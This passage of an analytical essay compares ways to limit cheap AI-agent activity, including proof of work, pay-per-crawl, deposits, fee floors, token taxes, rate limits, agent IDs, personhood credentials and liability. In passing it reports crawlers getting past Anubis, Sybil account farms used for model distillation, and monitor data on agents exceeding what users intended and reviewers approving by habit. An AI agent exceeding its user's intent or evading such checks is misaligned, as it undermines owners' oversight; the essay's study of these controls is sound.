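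| Value to the operator | Gain without the charge | Gain with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 0.093 cents | −0.907 cents |
| 2 cents | 1.993 cents | 0.993 cents |
| $5 | About $5 | About $4.99 |

The charge stops only the first message. This would remain true even if inference became free, because the charge makes up nearly all of the cost.

Whether a one-cent charge per message helps depends on how much each message costs other people. If a person has to read it, ten seconds of their time at $20 an hour costs about 5.6 cents. The charge is too low in that case, because it lets through a message worth only 2 cents to its sender. If a computer handles the message for a hundredth of a cent, the charge is too high and blocks harmless messages worth less than a cent to their senders. A message worth $5 to its sender might be a quotation that a customer asked for or an attempted fraud,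 and the charge would not stop either one.

### Paying with computation

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. They made the proposal after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They chose computing time over a fee because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp. This kind of requirement is now called proof of work. In one example, the puzzle takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check.

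Their simplest puzzle gives the sender a number x and a large prime p, and asks for a number y such that

y² ≡ x (mod p)

which means that y² and x leave the same remainder when divided by p. The recipient can check the answer with one multiplication. Finding it takes at least about log p multiplications by any known method, or roughly 1,000 for a prime of 1,024 bits.

In the full scheme, a central authority chooses the puzzle and keeps a secret shortcut for solving it. Bulk senders pay the authority a fee to use the shortcut, and the authority can pass the money on to the recipients. Recipients can also list regular correspondents, who don't have to solve the puzzle.

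Hashcash, a later system by Adam Back, needs no authority. The sender runs the recipient's address, the time and a counter through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The sender keeps changing the counter until the result starts with k binary zeros. This takes about 2^k attempts, so each extra zero doubles the work.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, including its purchase price, electricity and internet connection. Spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents an email, so a computer had to send 20,000 a day to break even. A 4.3-second puzzle would limit it to that number. But the price could return to its earlier peak of 0.1 cents, and a spammer who also wanted a dollar of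 profit would then need to send only 2,000 emails a day. Limiting the computer to 2,000 would take a 43-second puzzle.

Spammers could also use other people's computers, and Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of them. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would then mean limiting each hijacked computer to 250 emails a day, so each email would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

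An average computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 250 a day was only about four times normal use. Among about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average in a day. Many people also turned on their computers only shortly before sending email, which left little time to solve puzzles. Applied hour by hour, the limits would have inconvenienced 5% to 13% of legitimate users.

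The price of 0.1 cents now looks far too high. Rao and Reiley's estimate of spammers' worldwide revenue works out to about 0.00055 cents an email. If each email required a five-second puzzle, a computer could send about 17,000 a day and earn less than ten cents, much less than the dollar it cost to run. Filters were already removing most spam by then, so a short puzzle might have worked alongside them, but these figures don't show that it could have replaced them.

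Hijacked computers are harder to dismiss as a problem, because their owners pay for the work. According to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made proof of work unusable for email.

Charging much money through proof of work is also slow. A computer that costs $1 a day would have to work for more than 14 minutes to use up one cent.

### Anubis

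Some websites now use proof of work against AI companies' crawlers. A program called Anubis requires each visitor's browser to find a number whose hash starts with four hexadecimal zeros, which takes about 65,536 attempts. The visitor then gets a pass that lasts a week by default.

In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated what this would cost a crawler. He assumed one website for each of the 11,508 people who had starred the project on GitHub. A small virtual machine from Google's free tier could compute about two million hashes a second, enough to earn passes to all of the sites in about six minutes. Even on a computer that costs $1 a day, six minutes would cost less than half a cent.

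Zakaria (2026) had an AI write a tool that solves Anubis's puzzle or, if that fails, opens the page in a real browser. Zakaria points out that a crawler can solve the puzzle once and reuse the pass, which brings the average computation per page close to zero. Dwork and Naor had required that solving many puzzles together take at least as much computation per puzzle as solving each one alone. Anubis's puzzle may meet that requirement, but the pass defeats the requirement's purpose because one solution covers a week of visits, however many pages the crawler takes.

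A harder puzzle would burden people more than crawlers. Requiring two more hexadecimal zeros would make it 256 times as hard. Ormandy's small machine would then need about eight seconds to solve it, and that computing time would still cost only about a hundredth of a cent. A person with an old phone might have to wait much longer, and people with limited devices already complain about Anubis on its forums.

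Anubis did help for a while. Scrappey, a company that sells scraping tools, cites a report from the code-hosting site Codeberg that Anubis had blocked most scraping for several months. In August 2025 Codeberg said that many AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. Solving them cost too little to explain the earlier drop in scraping. More likely, the crawlers couldn't run the code that solved the puzzles until somebody rewrote the crawlers.

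### Charging crawlers money

A website can also charge crawlers directly. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages, launched a system for this in July 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), the site owner sets a price per request and decides which crawlers to charge, admit free or block. A crawler that requests a page without offering to pay gets a "402 Payment Required" response with the price, and can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay it. A crawler can also include a maximum price in its first request. Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site owner.

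The system depends on identifying the crawler. The crawler's operator has to register with Cloudflare and sign every request with a cryptographic key, so that nobody else can run up charges in its name. A crawler with no billing account can't buy the page, so the price blocks it, unless it passes for an ordinary browser and pays nothing.

At first each site had one flat price. Since June 2026, site owners have been able to vary the price by request and make some pages free, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026). This lets them match the charge more closely to what a request costs them. The crawler traffic cost Read the Docs about 0.007 cents per megabyte, so a one-cent charge for a one-megabyte page would be nearly 150 times the cost of the bandwidth.

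Most publishers want payment for their writing as well as for the bandwidth. In *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 Cloudflare post, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value" because an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare has begun experiments that pay publishers for use instead. For example, the search company Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's page appears in its results.

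Paying for use may be fairer to writers, but it removes the charge on each request. A crawler that fetches a page 100 times and never cites it would pay nothing. Conroy says more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare hopes to reduce this traffic by telling search companies which pages have changed. That could work for companies that want to save money, but a site that wants to limit requests still needs a price per request or a cap.

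Publishers also have little power to charge Google, the largest buyer. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that Google supplies about 88% of websites' referral traffic and uses the same crawler for search and AI. A site that blocked the crawler for not paying could lose its search visitors. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but say that nobody has settled how to value content. They work for Cloudflare, which sells tools for charging crawlers, so they have an interest in presenting this market as promising.

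### Deposits

A deposit charges senders only when their messages are unwelcome. The sender puts up an amount d and gets it back if the recipient accepts the message. If recipients accept a share q of a sender's messages, the average cost per message is

d × (1 − q)

With a one-cent deposit, a sender whose messages are welcome 95% of the time pays an average of 0.05 cents per message, and so can still afford to send messages worth 0.1 cents each. A spammer whose messages are welcome 1% of the time pays an average of 0.99 cents. Laurie and Clayton thought that IronPort's Bonded Sender, a scheme along these lines, might help with mailing lists.

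A deposit could have changed the incentives for people reporting bugs to curl. In 2025 the average report had an expected reward of about $57. A deposit of $60, lost if the maintainers rejected the report, would have eliminated the expected profit. At the average bounty of $1,150, someone who was right half the time would still have expected to gain about $545 per report. But $60 is a lot of money for a student in a poor country. Curl has also since stopped paying rewards, so an honest reporter would now be risking the deposit only for credit.

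Someone also has to decide whether each message deserves a refund. If the recipient does this by reading it, they have already lost the time the deposit was meant to protect. A recipient who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to reject good messages, although giving the money to a third party would remove this temptation. Fraud is a harder case, because a victim who believes the message may well accept it and return the deposit.

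### A minimum fee on blockchains

Blockchain fees can fall almost to zero when a network has spare capacity. A fee floor stops this by setting a minimum price per unit of gas, or computation. *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter*, a proposal for Ethereum itself, writes the rule as

b(t) = max(b_min, f(b(t−1), g(t)))

where b(t) is the fee in block t, b_min is the floor, and f is the existing formula, which adjusts the previous fee according to the gas used, g(t).

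The sender pays the fee. On Base, the network's operator collects it and sets the minimum fee. That minimum is off by default in the software that Base shares with OP Mainnet, according to documentation from Optimism, the project that develops the software.

*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) models trading bots that keep sending transactions until another attempt would no longer be profitable. If the available trades are worth V in total and each attempt costs c, the bots send about V/c attempts. Doubling the cost should halve the number of attempts, as long as the trades are worth the same.

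Base introduced a price floor in December 2025 and raised it four times by February. Wang and colleagues compared average daily gas use before and after each change. Prices are in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency.

| Date | New floor (gwei) | Change in spam | Change in other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5 | 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| December 18 | 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| January 23 | 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
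| February 3 | 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
| February 20 | 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

Spam's share of all gas fell from 27% to 9.8% after the second step, then ended at 9.9% even though the floor rose another tenfold. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices in January and February may have given the bots more trades to chase, which in the model would mean that V rose along with c. Base's record of changes lists no further increase in the floor up to November 2026.

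The charge is small even at the highest floor. A typical failed search by the most active kind of bot uses about 277,000 gas. If an ether is worth $2,000, the highest floor adds 0.28 cents to that search, compared with 0.01 cents at the first step. The charge in dollars also rises and falls with the price of ether, so a floor can weaken for reasons unrelated to spam.

The evidence from Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, is weaker. Entropy Advisors supported doubling the floor there. In a reply to Offchain Labs' *AIP*, a proposal to change the network's fees, it estimated that bots made 80% to 90% of daily transactions. In the 90 days after the floor doubled, spam fell by 23% and other use by 16%. Relative to other use, spam fell by about 8%, while the simple model predicts that it would halve. Three short-lived programs produced 45% of the network's spam in February, so a few operators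 could have changed the result substantially.

*To Wait or To Probe* (2026) examines which bots left Base. Bots that search for trades inside their own transactions produced nearly 95% of the spam from June 2025 to February 2026. While the floor was rising, their share of active bots fell from 22.0% to 8.4%, mostly because other kinds of bot became more numerous. The number of searching bots fell only from 42 to 35. Bots with many failures and small trades were the most likely to leave. A few bots that made trades of $10,000 to $100,000 kept searching because the floor hardly affected their profits.

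An earlier change on Base illustrates why a charge should apply to every attempt. In July 2025 the network began ordering transactions every fifth of a second, which made blind searches less likely to succeed. The number of searching bots fell from 782 to 157 between the comparison periods, but their total failed attempts rose by 3%. Each bot sent more than four times as many failed attempts per week of activity.

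A network's operator also earns money from the spam it is trying to reduce. Before that change, failed attempts supplied more than 60% of the priority fees (extra payments for an earlier place in line) that Base collected from these trading bots each week. An operator might therefore set the floor to raise revenue rather than to eliminate spam.

A blockchain can charge for every transaction on it because it processes all of them, but most agent activity doesn't pass through a single system. An agent can send an email, fill in a form or post a comment through thousands of different companies. An email provider or app store could set a minimum price for its own service, but users could move to a cheaper one.

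### Taxing tokens

A government could raise the price of inference everywhere by taxing tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on what AI companies bill for tokens. They aim to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI took over paid work, not to limit what agents do.

The AI company would pay the tax to the country where the customer uses the model, so countries without AI companies would also receive money. The firms that run the data centres would check the token count and report the tax due. If they couldn't verify the count from outside, they would apply a standard rate for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods don't work yet.

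A 10% tax would do very little to slow agents down. It would raise the cost of running the half-hourly agent on GPT-6 Luna from 11 cents a day to 12. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they would cancel out the tax in two weeks, or in about three weeks if they fall fivefold a year. The proposal also exempts businesses that use AI to provide something else, so it would not cover many of the agents that companies run.

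A percentage tax also shrinks as tokens get cheaper. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a computation tax would raise less from a more efficient model for the same 1,000 tokens of output. But if the efficiency gain lowers the token price, their token tax falls too. Only a tax of a fixed amount per token would avoid this.

A fixed tax would have much larger effects, but not always on the right agents, because the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much trouble an action causes other people. At $1 per million tokens, the Luna agent's daily cost would rise from 11 cents to $1.09, while the same agent on GPT-6 Astra would go from $10.80 to $11.78. If the tax counted cached text, it would add $5.95 to the 100-step task that reads 5.95 million tokens, even if the agent worked alone on its owner's files. The tax on an unwanted 300-token message would be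 0.03 cents.

Open-weight models make any token tax easier to avoid, because a company that runs one on its own hardware buys no tokens to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and building monitoring into the hardware. These measures might detect a large data centre, but they would miss a small model on a home computer, which is enough for some routine agents. A high tax would also give more people a reason to run their own models.

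Taxing foreign suppliers would be politically difficult. AI companies could move to countries with lower taxes, though a tax based on the customer's location would reduce the benefit of moving. The United States and China, where most of the leading companies are based, could also put pressure on countries that introduce the tax. Irwin and colleagues point to the American threat of tariffs in response to European taxes on digital services. They suggest that a group of countries act together, and cite the European Union's data protection law as a rule that survived American opposition.

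### Who gets priced out?

A flat charge first stops the people who gain least from an action or have the least money, whatever their intentions. At one cent per message, a volunteer sending 10,000 reminders about free vaccinations would have to find $100, while a fraudster who expects $5 from each message could easily pay the charge. Likewise, the bots that stayed on Base did so because their trades were profitable, not because they did less harm.

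A free allowance of 60 emails a day would protect most small users, since 93.5% of computers in Laurie and Clayton's data sent fewer than that. A spammer who wanted to send 100 million a day without paying would need about 1.7 million accounts, so the allowance works only if new accounts are hard to create in bulk. It also wouldn't cover the volunteer's 10,000 reminders. A deposit would suit the volunteer better if most recipients welcomed the reminders and the volunteer could raise $100 for a short time.

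The proof of work required can also depend on how suspicious the sender looks. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes using existing spam filters to decide which emails need proof of work. CircleID describes a similar plan by Camp and Liu, based on the sender's record. A computer that suddenly starts sending email is more than 95% likely to be sending spam, so it would face harder puzzles than one with a good history. These schemes spare most honest senders, but some newcomers would face harder puzzles because of other people's bad behaviour. The schemes also depend on a filter that can already recognise most spam, so proof of work mainly gives senders a way to get a message through after the filter has wrongly flagged it.

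Matching the charge to the harm would help well-meaning users whose actions cost others very little. Serving a megabyte to a crawler costs about 0.007 cents. At $20 an hour, reading an unwanted message costs 5.6 cents, and spending two hours checking a bug report costs $40. The most expensive costs almost 600,000 times as much as the cheapest, so no single price per action could suit them all. Recipients can set these charges better than a government can, because they know what each request costs them.

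These measures answer much of the objection about poor and well-meaning users, but they do little about profitable abuse. To deter a fraud that earns $5 a message, a charge would have to exceed $5, and it would have to apply to every message because nobody can tell in advance which ones are fraudulent. Even if the charge were a deposit, the volunteer would have to put up more than $50,000 to send the reminders.

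## Which limits work without a price?

Falling token prices don't weaken limits counted in actions, people or days. But most action limits apply per account, so they fail when one person can open thousands of accounts. Human approval and legal liability don't depend on token prices either, though reviewers soon approve requests out of habit, and a court can't punish an agent's owner if nobody can find them.

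### How a rate limit works

A rate limit is a ceiling on the number of requests or tokens an account may use in a period. Many services enforce it with a "token bucket", whose tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the text that models read. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r new ones an hour. Each action uses up one permit, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. In t hours it can take at most

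b + r × t

actions. Suppose the bucket holds 20 permits and gains 10 an hour. An agent that has been idle can send 20 messages at once, but after that only one every six minutes. It can send 260 messages on the first day and 240 a day from then on.

An agent with a daily budget B, a cost of c per message and a limit of L messages a day can send at most the smaller of B/c and L. With $1 a day and a cost of one cent per message, it can afford 100 messages, so a limit of 240 has no effect. If the price falls tenfold, it can afford 1,000 messages but can send only 240. A limit that has no effect at today's prices can therefore become the main constraint as prices fall.

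A usage limit holds as prices fall only if it counts activity rather than dollars. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for customers who pay by the token, lists limits in requests, tokens and dollars. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can make 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Haiku 5.5 and spend $500 a month. If a short sales message costs 0.007 cents to write, $500 pays for about 7.1 million of them, and a customer sending them at the maximum rate would reach the spending cap in 30 hours. If the price fell tenfold, the cap would allow 71 million messages and take more than 12 days to reach, but the limit of 4,000 requests a minute would stay the same.

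A limit on text tokens falls in between. Anthropic doesn't count cached input toward its limit, so if 80% of the input is cached, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million. At 96%, which is typical of long agent sessions, it allows 50 million. Newer models also tend to need fewer tokens for the same work, so a fixed number of tokens allows more work each year.

### Who can set the limit?

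A model provider can limit all of a customer's agents together, as Anthropic did with its weekly limits on subscribers. But the provider counts calls to the model, and a single call can produce a script that sends a thousand emails. The provider's limits also don't apply to anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. If one Nvidia GB300 chip supports 57.5 sessions at once and each short message takes 15 seconds, its owner can write about 330,000 messages a day.

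A platform where people build and run agents can limit how many they create. Anthropic's hosting service for agents accepts up to 300 requests a minute to create things such as agents and sessions. That is 432,000 a day, so the limit probably protects Anthropic's servers more than the people the agents contact. An operator who uses an open-source program such as OpenClaw can remove a limit from the code.

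Recipients can limit every agent that contacts them, whatever model it uses and wherever it runs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, explained in the Federal Register (2025) that AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 grant applications. For deadlines from September 25, 2025, it accepts at most six a year from each lead researcher, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*. Few researchers had ever averaged more than that. The NIH also rejects applications that AI has substantially written, but that rule is harder to enforce because the NIH has to detect AI text rather than just count applications.

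GitHub's cap on open pull requests also slows submissions when reviewers fall behind. If the cap is two and each review takes five days, a contributor who waits for the reviews can submit two requests every five days. According to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), drafts don't count toward the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. A contributor can also close one request to open another, so the cap limits the number open at once more reliably than the total submitted.

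### One person with thousands of accounts

Someone with N accounts, each limited to L messages, can send N × L messages. Getting round a limit by creating many identities is called a Sybil attack. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that such attacks are very hard to prevent without a central authority.

The proof starts from the fact that two strangers online can show they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest user can therefore pass as ρ users. If that user has an old phone, an attacker with 1,000 times its power can create 1,000 accounts. If the network tests accounts at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and create any number of accounts.

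Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop an attacker from creating many accounts. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that only a trusted authority can ensure that each participant has one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that he didn't say how the authority could do this.

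Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had hardly any defence against one person registering many agents. Anyone could register millions with a simple loop. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026, an average of 88 each (*Hacking Moltbook*). Wiz's Gal Nagli had registered about 500,000 of them, according to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All?* A limit of ten posts a day per agent would have allowed him five million posts a day.

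Companies that check their customers have the same trouble. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from Claude, only about 670 per account, to train their own models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The lowest standard spending cap is $500 a month per account, so 20,000 accounts would allow $10 million of spending a month. Anthropic traced the campaigns through signs that linked the accounts, including shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

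### Giving agents an ID

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with it. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as past incidents and links to any agents the instance has created. The company running the agent would sign the ID to prevent forgery, and would tie it to the agent's output so that nobody could attach it to a different agent.

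An ID like this doesn't prevent a Sybil attack, because an owner can start a thousand instances and get a valid ID for each. The links between agents are more useful for enforcing a quota. If an agent with a limit of 240 messages a day creates nine helpers, the ten of them could send 2,400. If the helpers' IDs link back to the original agent, a recipient can make all ten share the 240-message limit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users could still break the link by copying a conversation into a new instance by hand.

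The effect of a limit also depends on which identifier it uses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that agents running the same release of a model share the same fingerprint of its parameters. A limit on that fingerprint would make unrelated owners compete for the same permits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one service, from global ones. A local identifier is enough for one open-source project to cap an agent's pull requests. Catching someone who sends one request to each of hundreds of projects requires a global identifier, which also makes it easier to track everything the agent does.

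Agent operators need a reason to show an ID. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest giving agents a separate channel with higher rate limits than the one for people. An agent could still pose as a person, but it would then get a person's limit. If that limit is close to what someone can type in a day, it barely restricts real people, and the service doesn't need to work out who is human.

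An owner who runs an agent privately has no company to issue its ID. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them in advance. An investigator puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the AI company searches its records for that text to find the account. The method was nearly perfect when nobody tried to evade it, and a version that matches meaning instead of exact wording still worked when the text was paraphrased. But the method depends on the AI company's records, which don't include agents running on a private open-weight model.

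Identity checks in 2026 mostly apply to the account behind an agent. GitHub counts an agent's pull requests towards the limit of the person it works for, Anthropic's rate limits cover a whole organisation, and Cloudflare registers the companies that operate crawlers.

### Proving that a person is behind an account

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without giving their name. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a design in which a person enrols once and can then use the credential with many services. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, lets them show that their credential is valid. They can also prove that they have used it fewer times than a service allows, so the service can enforce a quota per person without knowing who anyone is.

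Several blockchain projects already run checks of this kind. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how people use such systems, describes Idena, which gives participants a test meant to be hard for machines, and BrightID, which relies on social connections. Other systems scan the iris. But AI keeps getting better at tests designed for people, checks based on social connections fail if enough members collude, and iris scans require people to trust whoever runs the scanner.

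People can also lend or rent out their credentials, but a quota limits what a rented credential is worth. At 240 messages a day, one credential allows 87,600 messages a year. The average spam email earned about 0.00055 cents in 2012, so a year of spam at that rate would earn about 48 cents. Few people would rent out their credential for less than that. But a fraudster who expects $5 a message could earn $1,200 a day from the same credential, and could pay its owner well.

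### Reputation

Services can give more freedom to accounts with a good record, but this works badly when users can get new names for free. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) shows why with a simple game. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. If everyone trusts newcomers, a cheater can take 2 points, change names and do it again in every round.

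Distrust of newcomers removes the advantage of starting again. If established players cheat every newcomer, someone who keeps starting again alternately loses one point and gains two, averaging half a point a round. Honest players who stay for a long time average close to one point a round. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does much better, so honest newcomers have to put up with poor treatment. Anthropic's low starting limits for new customers are a mild version of this treatment.

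Cheap agents weaken this defence if they can build the reputation themselves. Keeping 1,000 accounts active for a month with agents that run every half hour would cost $324,000 on GPT-6 Astra, $3,240 on GPT-6 Luna and $324 after another tenfold fall in price. A trial period deters Sybil attacks only if it requires something an agent can't do cheaply, such as producing work that a maintainer checks and accepts.

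### Privacy and exclusion

Linking agents to people creates records that others can misuse. Chan and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Such records can also leak. Wiz gained access to 35,000 email addresses on Moltbook and to the secret keys of every agent registered there, which would have let an attacker impersonate any agent.

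Rules that require legal names do the most harm to people who have reason to hide theirs or whose names don't match their official documents. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* mentions the protests over Google Plus's real-name policy in 2011 and Facebook's enforcement of its own in 2015. Friedman and Resnick observe that an online support group for people with AIDS couldn't function without anonymity. They propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, with no public link to the person's name. Someone expelled from a group would then find it much harder to return under a new name.

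This answers much of the privacy objection, but somebody still has to check that each person enrols only once, and people without documents or a suitable phone may fail that check. Invitation-only access also excludes people. Some open-source projects, such as the terminal program Ghostty, now accept pull requests only by invitation, according to heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop*. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that services slow down agents without an ID but still admit them, and ask for an ID mainly when an agent moves large sums of money or contacts people.

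### Human approval

An agent that needs permission for each action can't act faster than somebody can respond. A person who spends ten seconds on each decision can make 2,880 decisions in eight hours, whatever tokens cost. But a reviewer who stops reading and approves each action in one second can get through 28,800 in the same time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after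 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would. But users also avoid these requests in ordinary work. About a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or set the program to run commands without approval.

Anthropic's solution is to have an AI model check the agent's actions. In the same test, the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It is less reliable when an agent trying to complete its task goes further than its user intended. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of this in an earlier test, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. In August 2026, the company began making automatic checking the default for most subscribers. When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer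 way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to manual approval.

Replacing human approval with an automatic check for most actions is probably safer for the typical user, though Anthropic is evaluating its own product. It also removes a limit on agent activity, since those actions no longer wait for a person and the check gets cheaper as inference prices fall. Anthropic presents longer unattended work as one of the benefits.

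Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to bigger questions, though they may have disagreed with the plans more often. Even so, having people make a few decisions about what an agent should do, or whether it should keep running, seems a better use of their attention than having them review hundreds of single commands.

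### Liability

If owners have to pay for the harm their agents do, an action is worth running only when

value > c + p × F

where c is the cost of inference, p is the chance that the owner has to pay and F is the amount. The last term doesn't shrink when tokens get cheaper. It also depends on harm, unlike a rate limit or a price per token. A harmless message costs nothing extra, while a fraud that earns $5 a message stops being worthwhile if the owner has a one in a hundred chance of paying more than $500.

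The chance p that a harmful act leads to a payment can fall as the number of acts grows. Suppose investigators can handle 1,000 cases a year. If harmful acts rise from 100,000 to a million, p falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the payment needed to deter the same fraud rises to $5,000. Investigators can avoid this by combining all of one sender's acts in a single case. *IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of a scammer whose agent uses different AI companies to create helpers that make phone calls. If the helpers' IDs link to the original agent, police can trace all the calls to one person.

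Liability therefore requires a way to trace an agent's action to a person or company, because the agent isn't a legal person that a court can hold responsible. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests identifiers that link an action to the agent's user, its developers and the company that runs it. A trusted intermediary could keep the names from the public and release them for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

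The law also has to settle who pays when several people are involved, such as an employee who started an agent, a manager who approved it and their employer. Whoever is responsible must have enough money to pay and be within the court's jurisdiction, and somebody has to bring the case. For a single reader, an unwanted message that wastes 5.6 cents of their time isn't worth a lawsuit, even if the sender did the same to a million people. A regulator could act for all the recipients.

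### Which limits work together?

The table compares these brakes with the price-based and physical ones.

| Brake | Unit counted | Who sets it | Effect of a tenfold price fall | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference price | Text tokens | Providers and the market | Ten times weaker | Stops low-value actions, harmful or not |
| Spending cap | Dollars | Operator, employer or provider | Allows ten times as much use | Grows looser unless someone keeps lowering it |
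| Provider's rate limit | Requests or text tokens | AI company | None | Private open-weight models, many accounts |
| Platform's limit | Agents or steps | Agent platform | None | Operators change the code or the platform |
| Recipient's cap | Messages or requests per sender | Recipient | None | Many accounts, or one message to each of many recipients |
| Fixed charge or deposit | Actions | Recipient or network | None | Profitable abuse can pay |
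| Stopping rule or renewal | Steps or days | Operator or platform | None | Operators don't use it, or the agent restarts |
| Personhood credential | People | Issuer | None | Rented credentials, people who can't enrol |
| Reputation | Past behaviour | Platform or recipient | Weaker if agents can earn it | New names, unfair to newcomers |
| Human approval | Decisions | Operator | More requests per reviewer | Approval by habit |
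| Liability | Harm | Lawmakers and courts | More cases per investigator | Untraceable or penniless owners |
| Chip supply | Computing capacity | Manufacturers | None directly | Routine agents need very little |

The strongest defense against floods of messages combines a recipient's cap with a personhood credential. The cap covers messages from privately run open-weight models, which a provider's limit can't, and the credential stops one person from getting around the cap by opening new accounts. Someone could still send one message to each of a million recipients. A shared count across services would catch that, but it would also reveal more about where people go online. Where that is too intrusive, a small deposit is a better addition, because its cost adds up across recipients.

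Deterring profitable fraud also requires legal liability, because a fraudster can afford deposits and rented credentials. A court can't trace an entirely anonymous credential to a person, so it makes sense for an intermediary to hold the owner's name for large payments and automated phone calls. Proof of personhood is probably enough for posting comments or opening a pull request.

None of these measures stops a forgotten agent that sends a few harmless messages a day, but an expiry date with monthly renewal does. It requires one decision from a person instead of thousands. The platform has to apply it by default, because an owner who has forgotten an agent won't set a limit on it.

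Some combinations of limits add little protection because the same change weakens both. When token prices fall, a spending cap allows more agent activity, and the price itself discourages less of it. Provider limits and built-in approval prompts both fail when someone runs an open-weight model on software they control.

A fraudster in another country who uses such a model and rents other people's credentials escapes most of the limits in the table. A recipient's cap would still hold each credential to 240 messages a day. To send a million messages a day, the fraudster would need more than 4,000 people willing to rent out their credentials, and lower token prices wouldn't reduce what those people charge.
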